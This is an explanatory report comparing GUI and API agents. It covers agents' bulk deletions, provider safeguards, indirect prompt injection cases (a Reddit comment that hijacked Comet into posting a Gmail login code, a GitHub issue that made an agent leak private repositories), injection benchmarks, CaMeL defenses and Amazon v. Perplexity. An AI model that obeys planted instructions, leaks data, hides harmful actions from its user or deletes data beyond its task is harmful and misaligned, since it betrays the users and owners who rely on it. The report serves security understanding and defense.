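If an API agent's token grants access only to a project with 500 records, the agent can delete at most 500 records, however fast it works. Narrowly scoped tokens are therefore most valuable when an agent works fast and nobody is watching it.

The formula counts objects regardless of their value, so one production volume counts the same as one newsletter. It also ignores recovery. If the API agent deletes 60,000 records and the owner restores 99.9% of them, 60 are permanently lost. If the GUI agent deletes 12 and the application has no undo, the owner loses all 12. Lasting loss can therefore depend more on recovery than on speed. Losing data for a weekend can still be harmful even if it is recovered, as the rental companies' Saturday showed.

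### When clicks do more damage

A click can affect as many objects as an API request. In a mailbox with 40,000 messages, a GUI agent that chooses "Select all" and then "Delete" may trash every message in seconds. An API agent limited to one message per request, at ten requests a second, would trash 600 in a minute. In testing, OpenAI's Operator, a GUI agent, twice removed labels from emails in bulk by mistake.

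GUI agents can also run in many remote browsers at once. At the rate in the table, 500 browsers would affect 6,000 objects in a minute, and 5,000 browsers would match the API agent's 60,000. A single user is unlikely to run that many, but a company that automates its office work might run hundreds.

The three deletions don't show which kind of agent destroys data more often. All three involved structured access, but a count of public incidents would partly reflect where people deploy each kind of agent. Coding agents work close to databases and stored tokens, while many people use browser agents for shopping and filling in forms. To compare the risks, researchers would need to know how many tasks each kind performed with access to valuable data.

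### Limits an API provider can set

A rate limit is a maximum number of requests in a given time, after which the server rejects or delays the rest. Many providers use rate limits mainly to keep their servers from being overloaded, but a rate limit also slows down a faulty agent. A typical limit allows a short burst followed by a steady rate. If the burst is B requests and the steady rate is q per second, then:

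Requests accepted in T seconds ≤ B + qT

A rate limit that allows a burst of ten requests and then one per second lets an agent make at most 70 requests in a minute. If each request can delete 100 records, the agent can still delete 7,000 records in that minute. Crane lists the lack of a rate limit among Railway's failings, but the agent made a single request, which any useful rate limit would have allowed. The provider also has to limit how much each request can affect.

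A quota limits the total over a longer period, such as 50 deletions a day. It limits the damage even if nobody notices the problem until the next morning. But it also blocks legitimate cleanups that exceed it, and a person who often has to raise the quota may start doing so without checking why.

With soft deletion, the server marks an object as deleted and hides it but keeps the data, so mistakes can be reversed. With delayed destruction, the server schedules the permanent deletion for later and lets the owner cancel it. Railway now does both, waiting 48 hours before it permanently deletes the data. If this had applied to PocketOS's request, Crane could have restored the volume himself within minutes.

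The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. The 48 hours would have run from Friday to Sunday, which is long enough for a founder whose product has stopped working, but perhaps not for a company that closes for the weekend or an archive that people rarely open. An agent can still delete data permanently if its token lets it empty the trash or shorten the delay, so those operations need a separate permission. Soft deletion also doesn't protect data that an agent overwrites. To recover that data, the owner needs earlier versions of the record.

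Backups need separate credentials so that an agent that can delete a database can't also delete its backups. PocketOS lost both because a single request deleted them. A safer arrangement stores backups elsewhere, under an account that the agent and its tools never use, and lets the everyday account add backups but not delete them.

Crane also wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. Typing the volume's name, one of his examples, wouldn't achieve this, because an agent can put the name in its request. Approval by text message or email, another of his examples, is stronger if the agent can't read the messages. The server could hold the deletion until the owner approves it on another device.

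An approval step would break programs that have good reason to delete things unattended. Abdelwahab points out that automated deployment scripts rely on Railway's API to carry out authenticated requests immediately. A provider could require approval only for production data and let scripts delete test environments freely. Railway's own assistant similarly holds destructive operations until the user reviews them.

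### Limits on a GUI agent

Many of these protections also work for clicks, since the provider's server enforces them. The server can keep a deleted volume for 48 hours before erasing it permanently, whether the request came from a click or an API call. A website's confirmation prompt can also show the size of a bulk action, as in "Delete 40,000 messages?"

It is harder to limit only the agent when it uses a GUI. With an API, a provider can limit a token to 50 deletions a day while its owner can still delete thousands by hand. When a GUI agent shares the owner's session, the provider has to apply the limit to both or to neither. A separate account for the agent avoids this if the application can give that account a lower quota.

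The agent's developer can also limit the number of clicks per minute or the total number of steps. This leaves more time to stop a long series of mistakes, but it doesn't limit how much damage a single click, such as one on "Delete all", can do.

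## Hidden instructions in web pages and tool results

The three deletions were caused by the agents' own mistakes. An attacker can cause similar harm on purpose by planting instructions where an agent will read them, which is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker does not need the user's password or access to the user's computer. A comment on a public web page can be enough if the agent reading it is also signed in to the user's email.

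Injection works because a language model receives the user's request and the material it reads as parts of one input. Developers can mark the user's words and train the model to give them priority. But the model has to read third-party text in order to summarize it or act on it, and it sometimes follows instructions in that text. GUI agents and API agents share this weakness, but they differ in where an attacker can place text and in what a hijacked agent can reach.

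### A stranger's review on a page and in a field

Suppose a user asks a GUI agent to find a quiet hotel. The agent takes a screenshot of a booking site, which shows the site's own buttons, guest reviews, an advertisement and a cookie pop-up. Several parties supplied this content, but the model receives a single image that doesn't record who supplied which part.

An API might return one of the reviews like this:

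```
{
  "hotel": "Miramar",
  "rating": 4,
  "review": {
    "author": "guest_311",
    "text": "Good breakfast. [instructions to the agent]"
  }
}
```

The developer's software can now identify exactly which words came from a guest. It can drop the `text` field and pass only the rating to the model, so the planted instructions never reach it. But a rating of 4 doesn't show whether the rooms are quiet. If the agent needs that information, the model has to read the `text` field, including anything the guest planted in it.

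API agents are also vulnerable through their tools' descriptions. A connector gives the model a short description of each tool and when to use it, and whoever controls the connector can put instructions in that text.

The screen offers attackers some methods that a text field doesn't. An advertisement can imitate one of the site's buttons, and an image can contain text that a person doesn't notice. Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) describes an attack that uses such text against Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI assistant from the search company Perplexity. Watching the screen is little protection against this attack, because the user sees an ordinary picture. Anthropic points out that a browser agent can visit addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files, and an attacker who influences the agent can exploit all of these actions.

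### A hijacked browser and a hijacked connector

*Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, had already demonstrated in August 2025 how a Reddit comment could take control of Comet's assistant. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing its own agent.

In the demonstration, a user asked Comet to summarize a Reddit page, and one of the comments contained hidden instructions. The assistant followed them without any further action from the user. It collected the user's email address and a one-time login code from the user's Gmail account, then posted both in a public reply. An attacker could use them to take over the user's Perplexity account.

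The task required reading one page, but Comet's assistant could act on every site where the user was signed in. Browsers' same-origin policy normally stops one website from reading another's data, but it didn't help here because the assistant could open both sites itself, as the user could. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that University of Washington researchers tested seven browsers with agents in early 2026, and that in four of them an injection on one page could make the agent read data from another site.

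Perplexity made its first fix two days after Brave reported the problem in July 2025, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. A later version seemed to stop the attack, so Brave published its findings on August 20. Later testing showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully blocked this kind of attack, and Brave reported the problem again.

Chaikin and Kaul Sahib recommended changes that wouldn't depend on the model recognizing an attack. They proposed keeping agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing, so that a request for a summary doesn't also give the assistant access to email. They also proposed asking the user immediately before sensitive actions, such as sending a message, whatever the agent had planned. Kaul Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its Atlas browser.

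In the GitHub case, the agent used only structured requests. GitHub stores software projects in public or private repositories, and anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, in a public one. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test by the security company Invariant Labs in May 2025. A user of the Claude Desktop app, which was connected to GitHub through GitHub's official MCP connector, asked the agent to look at the open issues in a public repository. One issue contained planted instructions. The agent read the user's private repositories and published details from them in the public one, including the user's salary and plans to move to South America.

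heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the demonstration exploited no bug in the connector. The agent could read the private repositories because the connector acted through the user's account. The attacker also did not have to tamper with a tool's description, a separate method that Invariant Labs calls tool poisoning. Claude Desktop asked users by default to approve each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many choose "Always Allow" and stop checking.

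Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* identifies three conditions that together make such theft possible: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's instructions and a way to send information out. Both agents met all three. An agent that lacks any one of them can't send private data to an attacker this way, though it may still do harm, such as by deleting files.

Perplexity could change Comet, but Invariant Labs argued that GitHub couldn't solve its problem alone by patching the connector's server. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* accordingly described the flaw as having no obvious fix. Invariant Labs recommended limiting the agent to the repositories it needs, and published a rule that allows only one repository per session. For any two GitHub calls i and j in a session:

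repository(i) = repository(j)

The agent in the demonstration would have broken this rule with its first request for a private repository. Software can check the rule without judging whether the issue's text looks suspicious, because every request names its repository. Invariant Labs had a commercial interest in recommending it, since the company offered software that enforces such rules, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that product. A token limited to the public repository would also have prevented the theft.

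A similar rule limiting browser agents to one website per task would have kept Comet out of Gmail. It would also block much of what people want from these agents, such as comparing prices at two shops.

### A competition to hijack agents

Neither case shows which kind of agent is easier to hijack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The attackers' text reached tool-calling agents through fields such as messages and reviews, coding agents through places such as comments and configuration files, and GUI agents through page elements such as sidebars and advertisements. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it in its final reply to the user.

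| Kind of agent | Scenarios | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 18 | 4.82% |
| Computer use, through screenshots | 8 | 3.13% |
| Coding | 15 | 2.51% |

Tool-calling agents were the easiest to hijack overall, but two models were more vulnerable when they used the screen. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 1.1% of the time through the screen and 0.6% through tools. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 16.2% and 8.9%.

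The scenarios also differed in their tasks and harmful actions, so the gap between 4.82% and 3.13% may have little to do with the interface. Eight screen scenarios are a small sample of the software people use. Under the scoring rules, the user reads only the agent's final reply, so a GUI agent gets no credit for actions a user might see and stop.

Attackers in the competition could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to produce. Real attackers seldom know this much, and Dziemian and colleagues describe the competition's attack success rates as an upper bound for attacks with a single chance to influence the agent. Overall rates ranged from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's family and training seemed to affect its rate more than its general ability did.

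Attacks that worked on resistant models also often worked on other models. Of the 44 attacks in the benchmark that had hijacked Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% also succeeded against the other models, depending on the model.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs compared Claude Code with OpenAI's coding agent Codex in a test that Anthropic commissioned. Trajectory Labs used 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if the agent took an action that would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing fraud.

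Each product ran with its automatic reviewer (auto mode in Claude Code, Auto-review in Codex) and without it (bypass mode and Full Access). Anthropic published percentages, from which the approximate counts below follow:

| Agent and mode | Success rate | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% for each | 0 of 720 for each |
| Latest Claude models, bypass mode | 0.09% on average | About 2 of 2,160, if the average covers the same three models |
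| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Full Access | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

Auto-review stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that had succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode, which left it almost nothing to stop. The zeros are therefore good evidence of those models' own resistance, but they show little about how well auto mode works.

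Some tasks returned results to the agent as text, while others required it to use a browser through screenshots. Anthropic reports that success rates differed between the two groups and that OpenAI's models had higher rates on browser tasks. It shows the split in a chart but doesn't give the figures in its text. For the Claude models in auto mode, both rates must have been zero.

Ten runs of one scenario provide less information than ten different scenarios. If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. But if each scenario either works or fails on nearly every run, there are effectively only 72 cases, and the success rate for new scenarios could be as high as about 4%.

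The comparison between vendors has further weaknesses. Anthropic paid for the test and published the results. The Claude models ran at high reasoning effort and GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published, and the new version could change the results.

Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't among the models tested, so none of the tested models faced attacks tailored to it. An attacker who adapted to Opus 5 might do better. The choice of target could also affect the comparison. Dziemian and colleagues' results suggest that attacks strong enough to hijack a resistant Claude model will work well on other companies' models, while Anthropic may have trained its newer models against attacks that worked on the older ones.

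Both products used the same browser integration, which Trajectory Labs built from MCP tools that control Chrome. The test left out the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions. In Anthropic's late-2025 tests of its extension, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards.

A web page can compromise an agent even if the agent passes tests against planted instructions. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger used a web page to hijack Claude Code in 60% to 80% of a small number of runs, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. But Willison accepted a reader's point that the model never followed malicious instructions from the site.

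### What the developers publish

Developers' own tests are harder to compare because they cover different interfaces and give attackers different numbers of attempts. Both can change the results considerably, even for one model. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in a coding environment failed. When the model worked through a GUI, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

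Anthropic reports that the largest agent safety gains in Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, were in resistance to prompt injection, across coding, computer use and browser use. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That result is for Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software, and another company's browser agent built on the same model may lack some of the protections.

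OpenAI has published less about injections that arrive through the screen. VentureBeat compared the companies' safety documents and found one injection test for GPT-5.5. The test covered connectors and used known attacks. According to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% for resistance to indirect injection. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, nearly three in every 100 succeeded. A single score for all indirect injections can't show whether a screen or a connector is safer.

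VentureBeat found no published prompt injection results for Google's Gemini 3 models. Google does test auto browse, the agent in its Chrome browser. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes the sealed test environment, which contains thousands of imitation websites. The agent sees ordinary web addresses there, so it is less likely to recognize a test and behave differently.

The number of attempts can matter more than the headline rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

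Chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan in which a single attack on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time. The measured rate was 20.0%, because a scenario that has resisted ten attacks is more likely than average to resist the next. Repetition still helps the attacker a great deal. Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts was 2.0%, and comparing it with GPT-5.6 Sol's single-attack rate of 3.1% would badly understate the difference between the models.

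These results don't show that either screens or tools are safer in general. Tool calling was more vulnerable across the competition, Opus 4.6 was much more vulnerable in the GUI, and Opus 5 resisted every attack in its browser test. A user choosing between a connector and a browser would need results for both from the same model, with the same safeguards and an equally persistent attacker.

### Training and filters

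Retraining a model on successful attacks can make it more resistant, but training on more of them doesn't always help. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes tests of tool-calling agents by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They trained one copy of a small model on 7,132 successful attacks from one automated tool, and another copy on 4,282 from a second tool. The copy trained on more attacks was less resistant to new ones. At worst, attackers hijacked it in 19 of 40 tests, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy.

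The researchers think the larger collection contained many rewordings of a few tricks. They built a system that rewards attacks for using new techniques and trains the agent to check each action against the user's request. Standard attacks on the resulting agents succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who could rewrite their text about 250 times still hijacked up to four of the 40 most vulnerable tasks.

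Filters can remove information the agent needs. PromptGuard, a detection tool, discards the whole of any email or document it flags. In one test, it blocked slightly more attacks than the researchers' system did, but the agent finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks.

### Writing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, doesn't depend on the model recognizing an attack. An ordinary agent chooses each action after reading whatever the last one returned:

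Ordinary agent: next action = f(request, everything read so far)

An attacker who controls part of what the agent reads can influence every later action. CaMeL separates the user's request from outside text. A planning model receives only the request and writes the whole plan as a short program, which an interpreter, a piece of ordinary software, then runs. When a step requires understanding outside text, the interpreter passes the text to a second, quarantined model, which can return an answer but can't change the plan.

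If a user asks for a summary of a hotel's reviews and wants it sent to Ana, the plan might be:

```
reviews = get_reviews("Miramar")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarize these reviews", reviews)
send_email(to="ana@example.com", body=summary)
```

An instruction in one of the reviews can make the summary false, but it can't change Ana's address or add a step that opens the user's bank account. This property is called control flow integrity, and it means that the planner alone determines which operations can run, in what order and under what conditions. In the GitHub demonstration, a plan to list and summarize the issues in one public repository would not have included a request for a private one.

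Control flow integrity doesn't protect the values that pass through the plan. If the user had asked the agent to send the summary to the address on the hotel's page, a planted address could redirect it. CaMeL handles such cases with rules about where data came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes checks on individual tool calls that consider the data's origin. A rule could, for example, forbid sending private files to an address found on a web page. The paper also points out that CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python whose remaining features, such as error handling, make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

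The design works best when the planner can foresee the steps. It fails on a request like "do the three things Ana lists in her email" because the steps are in the email. API agents face this limit too, but it affects GUI agents much more often.

### When the next step depends on the screen

Under this design, a GUI agent's planner can't see the screen, so it has to write instructions without any information about what's on it. The page might have a cookie notice, the browser might already be open, or the button might be in an unexpected place.

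Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL by having the planner prepare for such possibilities in advance. A fragment of a plan might look like this:

```
if check("Is a cookie notice covering the page?"):
    click(find("the button that closes the notice"))
click(find("the check-in date"))
```

The quarantined model looks at the screen, answers the question and supplies the coordinates. The planner never sees its answers. An attacker's text can't make the agent do something the plan doesn't contain, but the plan has to contain a branch for everything that might happen:

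| Average per plan | AgentDojo, with named tools | Desktop tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |

AgentDojo is a test environment for agents that use tools such as email and a calendar. Plans there are short because each tool has a known purpose and returns data in a known form. About half of the steps in the desktop plans were alternatives that didn't run.

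Agents completed far fewer tasks with this protection. Foerster and colleagues tested a protected Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent on the 109 OSWorld tasks that the unprotected version had completed. It completed 31 (28.4%) on the first attempt and 62 (56.9%) in at least one of five attempts. They base their claim that the method retains up to 57% of performance on the second figure. A real user doesn't have a checking program to pick out the successful attempt, and four failed attempts at a purchase could leave four unwanted orders.

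Foerster and colleagues also report a 19% improvement for a small open model, UI-TARS, but they count the best of three protected attempts. On its first protected attempt, UI-TARS completed 51 of the 339 tasks that OSWorld can score automatically, compared with 60 without protection. All the unprotected agents were limited to 15 steps, which lowered the baseline for the protected ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 37.7% here, compared with its published score of 58.1% with 50 steps.

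Better planning models may recover some of this loss. When the same planner worked with three quite different screen models, success rates over five attempts differed by at most about three percentage points, so the planner seemed to matter most. Weaker planners left out branches for unexpected screens.

The protected agents were also still vulnerable to what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, in which an attacker deceives the quarantined model so that the agent follows a harmful path already in the plan. In their example, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan allows the agent to close a cookie notice, and the quarantined model reports the advertisement's position. The agent clicks there and opens the attacker's website, although no instruction has changed the plan.

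Rules about data can limit such deception when actions have clear meanings. For example, software can forbid `send_email` to an unknown address. To judge a click, it would have to rely on the screen reading of the quarantined model, which the attacker has deceived. Foerster and colleagues tried checking that model's answers against the page's underlying structure and against a second model. Some of their fake notices passed the first check, and the second had difficulty catching the fakes without also blocking legitimate clicks. They suggest adding protection beneath the agent, such as a browser sandbox.

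These plans are also harder for a user to approve in advance because they are longer. A plan that uses named tools might have five calls that state the recipient and the file. The average desktop plan has about eight times as many, and it can't show where the agent will click because the quarantined model finds the positions only once the plan is running.

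## Amazon v. Perplexity: what a website can do about agents using its pages

A hijacked agent is a problem for the website as well as the user. If a planted comment makes an agent buy something, the shop has to deal with the order, the complaint and the refund. Amazon raised risks of this kind in its lawsuit against Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser. Brave's researchers had already hijacked Comet through a Reddit comment. The courts have so far concentrated on the narrower question of whether the customer or Perplexity accesses Amazon's computers when Comet shops for a customer.

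### From a pause in 2024 to a lawsuit

The dispute began with an earlier Perplexity product, "Buy with Pro", which placed orders for paying subscribers through a small number of Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon first complained on November 19, 2024, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. One objection was that customers could have trouble returning products bought through somebody else's account. Amazon's lawyer writes in a letter to Perplexity, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), that Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the companies had agreed on terms.

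Comet worked differently because it ran on the customer's computer and used the customer's account. Amazon noticed Comet in its store in August 2025 and asked Perplexity to make the agent identify itself. According to Kaba, Perplexity refused, Amazon blocked Comet, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. Kaba also accuses Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome.

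Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission even if the customer had given theirs, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Stays during the appeal prevented the injunction from taking effect, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), although some press accounts imply that it kept Comet out of Amazon for months.

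On August 4, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, threw out the injunction and sent the lawsuit back to Judge Chesney's court, where Amazon can continue to pursue it. On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. The court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the injunction on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

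### Who "accessed" Amazon

Amazon's main claim relies on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 anti-hacking law. Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or beyond what it was allowed, obtained information from it, and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The outcome of the appeal depended on whether Perplexity had "accessed" a computer within the meaning of the law.

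Suppose a customer asks Comet to buy a 12-pack of soda. The browser, running on the customer's computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it. Comet's assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, where a model chooses the next step. The servers send the instruction back to the browser, which carries it out. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, according to the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and three other organizations in support of Perplexity.

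An earlier Supreme Court decision had defined access as entering a computer system or a part of one. The CFAA applies to "whoever" does this, which the judges read as a person, and they held that the assistant is a tool. Given this arrangement, they concluded that the customer enters Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. According to the summary of the opinion in SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), receiving screenshots and sending back instructions is not by itself entry.

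The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret a truly ambiguous criminal law in favor of the defendant. Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary customers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity access Amazon's computers, and the judges doubted that Congress intended this. Amazon's second claim relied on a California law that defines access more broadly. It failed for the same reason, because that law also applies to the person who accesses a computer or causes the access.

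Amazon countered, plausibly, that the customer isn't the only one accessing the store. At the hearing in June, its lawyer pointed out that the shopping would stop if someone cut the connection between Perplexity and the customer's computer. Judge Eric Tung similarly suggested that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity" and Perplexity then enters, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia.

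Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technical analysis of the case, argues that the agent's connection to Perplexity is an incidental design choice. Perplexity could ship a smaller model that runs on the customer's computer, and the agent would keep shopping without that connection. Amazon would probably object just as much. But the analysis also identifies a problem for Perplexity. A company that controls a browser remotely could send it instructions unrelated to the user's request. The traffic would still come from the user's computer, although the user would not be directing it.

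An earlier Ninth Circuit decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, had helped Amazon win in March. Power Ventures, a company that collected people's social media accounts in one place, kept accessing Facebook after Facebook blocked it and told it to stop, and the court held it liable. The judges in the Comet case treated that decision as different from their case because it mostly concerned authorization, while they had to decide who had accessed the site at all.

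### What the ruling left open

The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on this claim, based on the evidence so far. They expressly declined to set general legal rules for AI agents or to decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as under tort law (civil wrongs other than breach of contract). Because the claim failed on access, they didn't need to decide whether Comet's shopping was authorized.

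A website can also still use contract law. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman quotes a footnote from the opinion confirming that Amazon can still regulate access to its site through its terms of service for users. According to PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it*, Amazon's Conditions of Use already have a section on agents, which covers any software that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for someone. Kaba says the conditions require agents to identify themselves.

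Amazon could enforce those terms against its customers, for example by closing the account of someone who used Comet. Goldman worries that if more sites set such conditions, people could break them without knowing it. Educated Guesswork adds that the same kind of term could forbid ad blockers. The Ninth Circuit didn't decide whether any of Amazon's terms are enforceable, or whether Perplexity is liable when its users break them.

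The ruling may not protect agents that run somewhere other than the user's computer. "Buy with Pro" used accounts that Perplexity controlled, and OpenAI's cloud browser runs on a remote computer that OpenAI provides. When the machine that contacts the shop belongs to the agent's developer or its supplier, a court might more readily find that the developer accessed the shop's computers. Goldman expects courts to examine closely what developers do for their users, without a clear line between helping a user act and acting themselves.

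This gives a developer worried about liability a reason to run the agent in the customer's own browser. There, the agent can be hardest for the shop to tell apart from the customer, and a hijacked agent may also reach the customer's email.

### Protecting customers and protecting advertising

Kaba argues that Amazon needs to know which visitors are agents so it can monitor them and restrict any that put customers at risk. He cites press reports of prompt injection and phishing attacks on Comet. He also cites Perplexity's terms, which he says allow the company to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them secure.

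EFF's brief answers the point about passwords by explaining that Comet stores the user's Amazon password only on the user's device and never sends it to Perplexity. The cookie that keeps the user logged in also stays in the browser, which sends it to Amazon with each request. But a hijacked agent in a logged-in browser can place an order without the password.

Educated Guesswork points out that browser developers could in theory isolate sites from one another, so that instructions on other websites couldn't reach a customer's Amazon account. They would have a harder time stopping an instruction hidden in a product photo on Amazon itself, but Amazon hosts the photo and could try to detect the attack.

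The analysis compares the damage prompt injection could do with the damage from an ordinary browser security flaw, which raises the question of why Amazon would sue over one and not the other. Its partial answer is that working browser exploits are valuable, so few attackers would waste one on stealing an iPad through somebody's Amazon account. If prompt injection is easy, that theft might be worth the effort.

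Amazon also complains about ordinary mistakes, saying Comet may not choose the best price or delivery method. Kaba says Comet doesn't offer customers the option of adding a product to an existing delivery. The judges found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak and its evidence of cyber risk limited, and they expected customers to blame a worse shopping experience on the assistant they had chosen. These findings concern only the evidence Amazon submitted and don't establish that Comet is safe to use in a shopping account.

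Both companies also have money at stake. Sellers pay Amazon to place sponsored products near the top of many search results, and an agent can ignore these listings. Perplexity said in response to the suit that agents "don’t have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on Amazon, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity, in its appeal, accused Amazon of trying to stifle competition to promote its own AI tools. Perplexity's shopping assistant is worth much less if it can't shop at Amazon.

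Amazon's public position goes beyond security. In a statement on Comet, Amazon argues that shopping agents should respect a provider's decision "whether or not to participate". It compares the agents to food delivery apps and the providers to restaurants. Amazon had repeatedly asked Perplexity to remove Amazon from Comet. The label that would let Amazon slow down a hijacked agent would also let it exclude a well-behaved competitor, and an outsider would have trouble telling which it was doing.

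### What the shop's server receives

When a customer clicks "Add to cart", the browser sends the shop a request. A simplified version might look like this:

```
POST /cart/add
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 ... Chrome/149.0.0.0 Safari/537.36
Cookie: session=8f2c...

item=soda-12-pack&quantity=1
```

If an agent clicks a button in a customer's browser, the browser sends the same request as when the customer clicks it. The cookie identifies the customer's session, but nothing in the request records who decided to click, so the shop has to infer this from other evidence.

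The `User-Agent` line is supposed to name the browser, but the browser can put anything there. Chrome's line also contains the names of older browsers, because websites used to withhold features from browsers they didn't recognize. Educated Guesswork notes that Vivaldi and Brave, which share Chrome's underlying code, mostly send Chrome's line too. Comet's use of Chrome's line is therefore weaker evidence of deception than Kaba suggests. But Amazon wanted to know when an agent was acting, and the name "Comet" wouldn't show that, since people can also use Comet to shop for themselves.

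A request's network address shows where it came from. Comet's requests normally come from the customer's own connection. A cloud browser sends its requests from a data center, which a shop can often recognize from lists of known addresses. But some people also reach the web through data centers because they use a virtual private network (VPN), and operators of scraping programs, which copy websites in bulk, can avoid such checks by sending their traffic through home connections.

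A website can sometimes detect an agent by its timing. The server can record when each request arrives, and an agent that sends a screenshot to a model before every step may pause for several seconds even on a simple page. Scripts in the page can also record how the pointer moves, how a person scrolls and how long each keystroke takes. Software may click the exact center of a button without first moving the pointer toward it, or fill in an address all at once. But people can produce similar signs, since password managers also fill in forms all at once and people who use screen readers often navigate without a mouse. An agent's developer can also add random delays and pointer movements to make it look more like a person.

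Behavior over a whole visit is another clue. An agent may compare 40 similar products in a fixed order, ignore every advertisement and buy at 3 AM, although some customers do this too.

Even a good detector can flag mostly people if agents are rare. Let π be the share of sessions in which an agent is acting, d the share of those that the detector flags, and f the share of ordinary sessions that it flags by mistake. Then:

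Share of flagged sessions with an agent = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose the detector catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 2% of people. If agents account for 1% of sessions, only 31% of the flagged sessions involve an agent, so a shop that blocks every flagged session will mostly block people. If agents account for 20% of sessions, the figure rises to 92%. Detection therefore becomes more useful as agents become more common, provided that developers don't learn to evade it.

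### When a block also stops the customer

Even when the shop detects an agent correctly, any limit it sets on the shared session also covers the customer. Let h be the customer's requests per minute, g the agent's and q the limit:

h + g ≤ q

If a customer and their agent share a limit of 60 pages a minute, and the agent opens 55, the customer can open only five. If the shop suspends the account, the customer can't track a delivery or return a faulty item. If it blocks the customer's network address, everyone in the household loses access.

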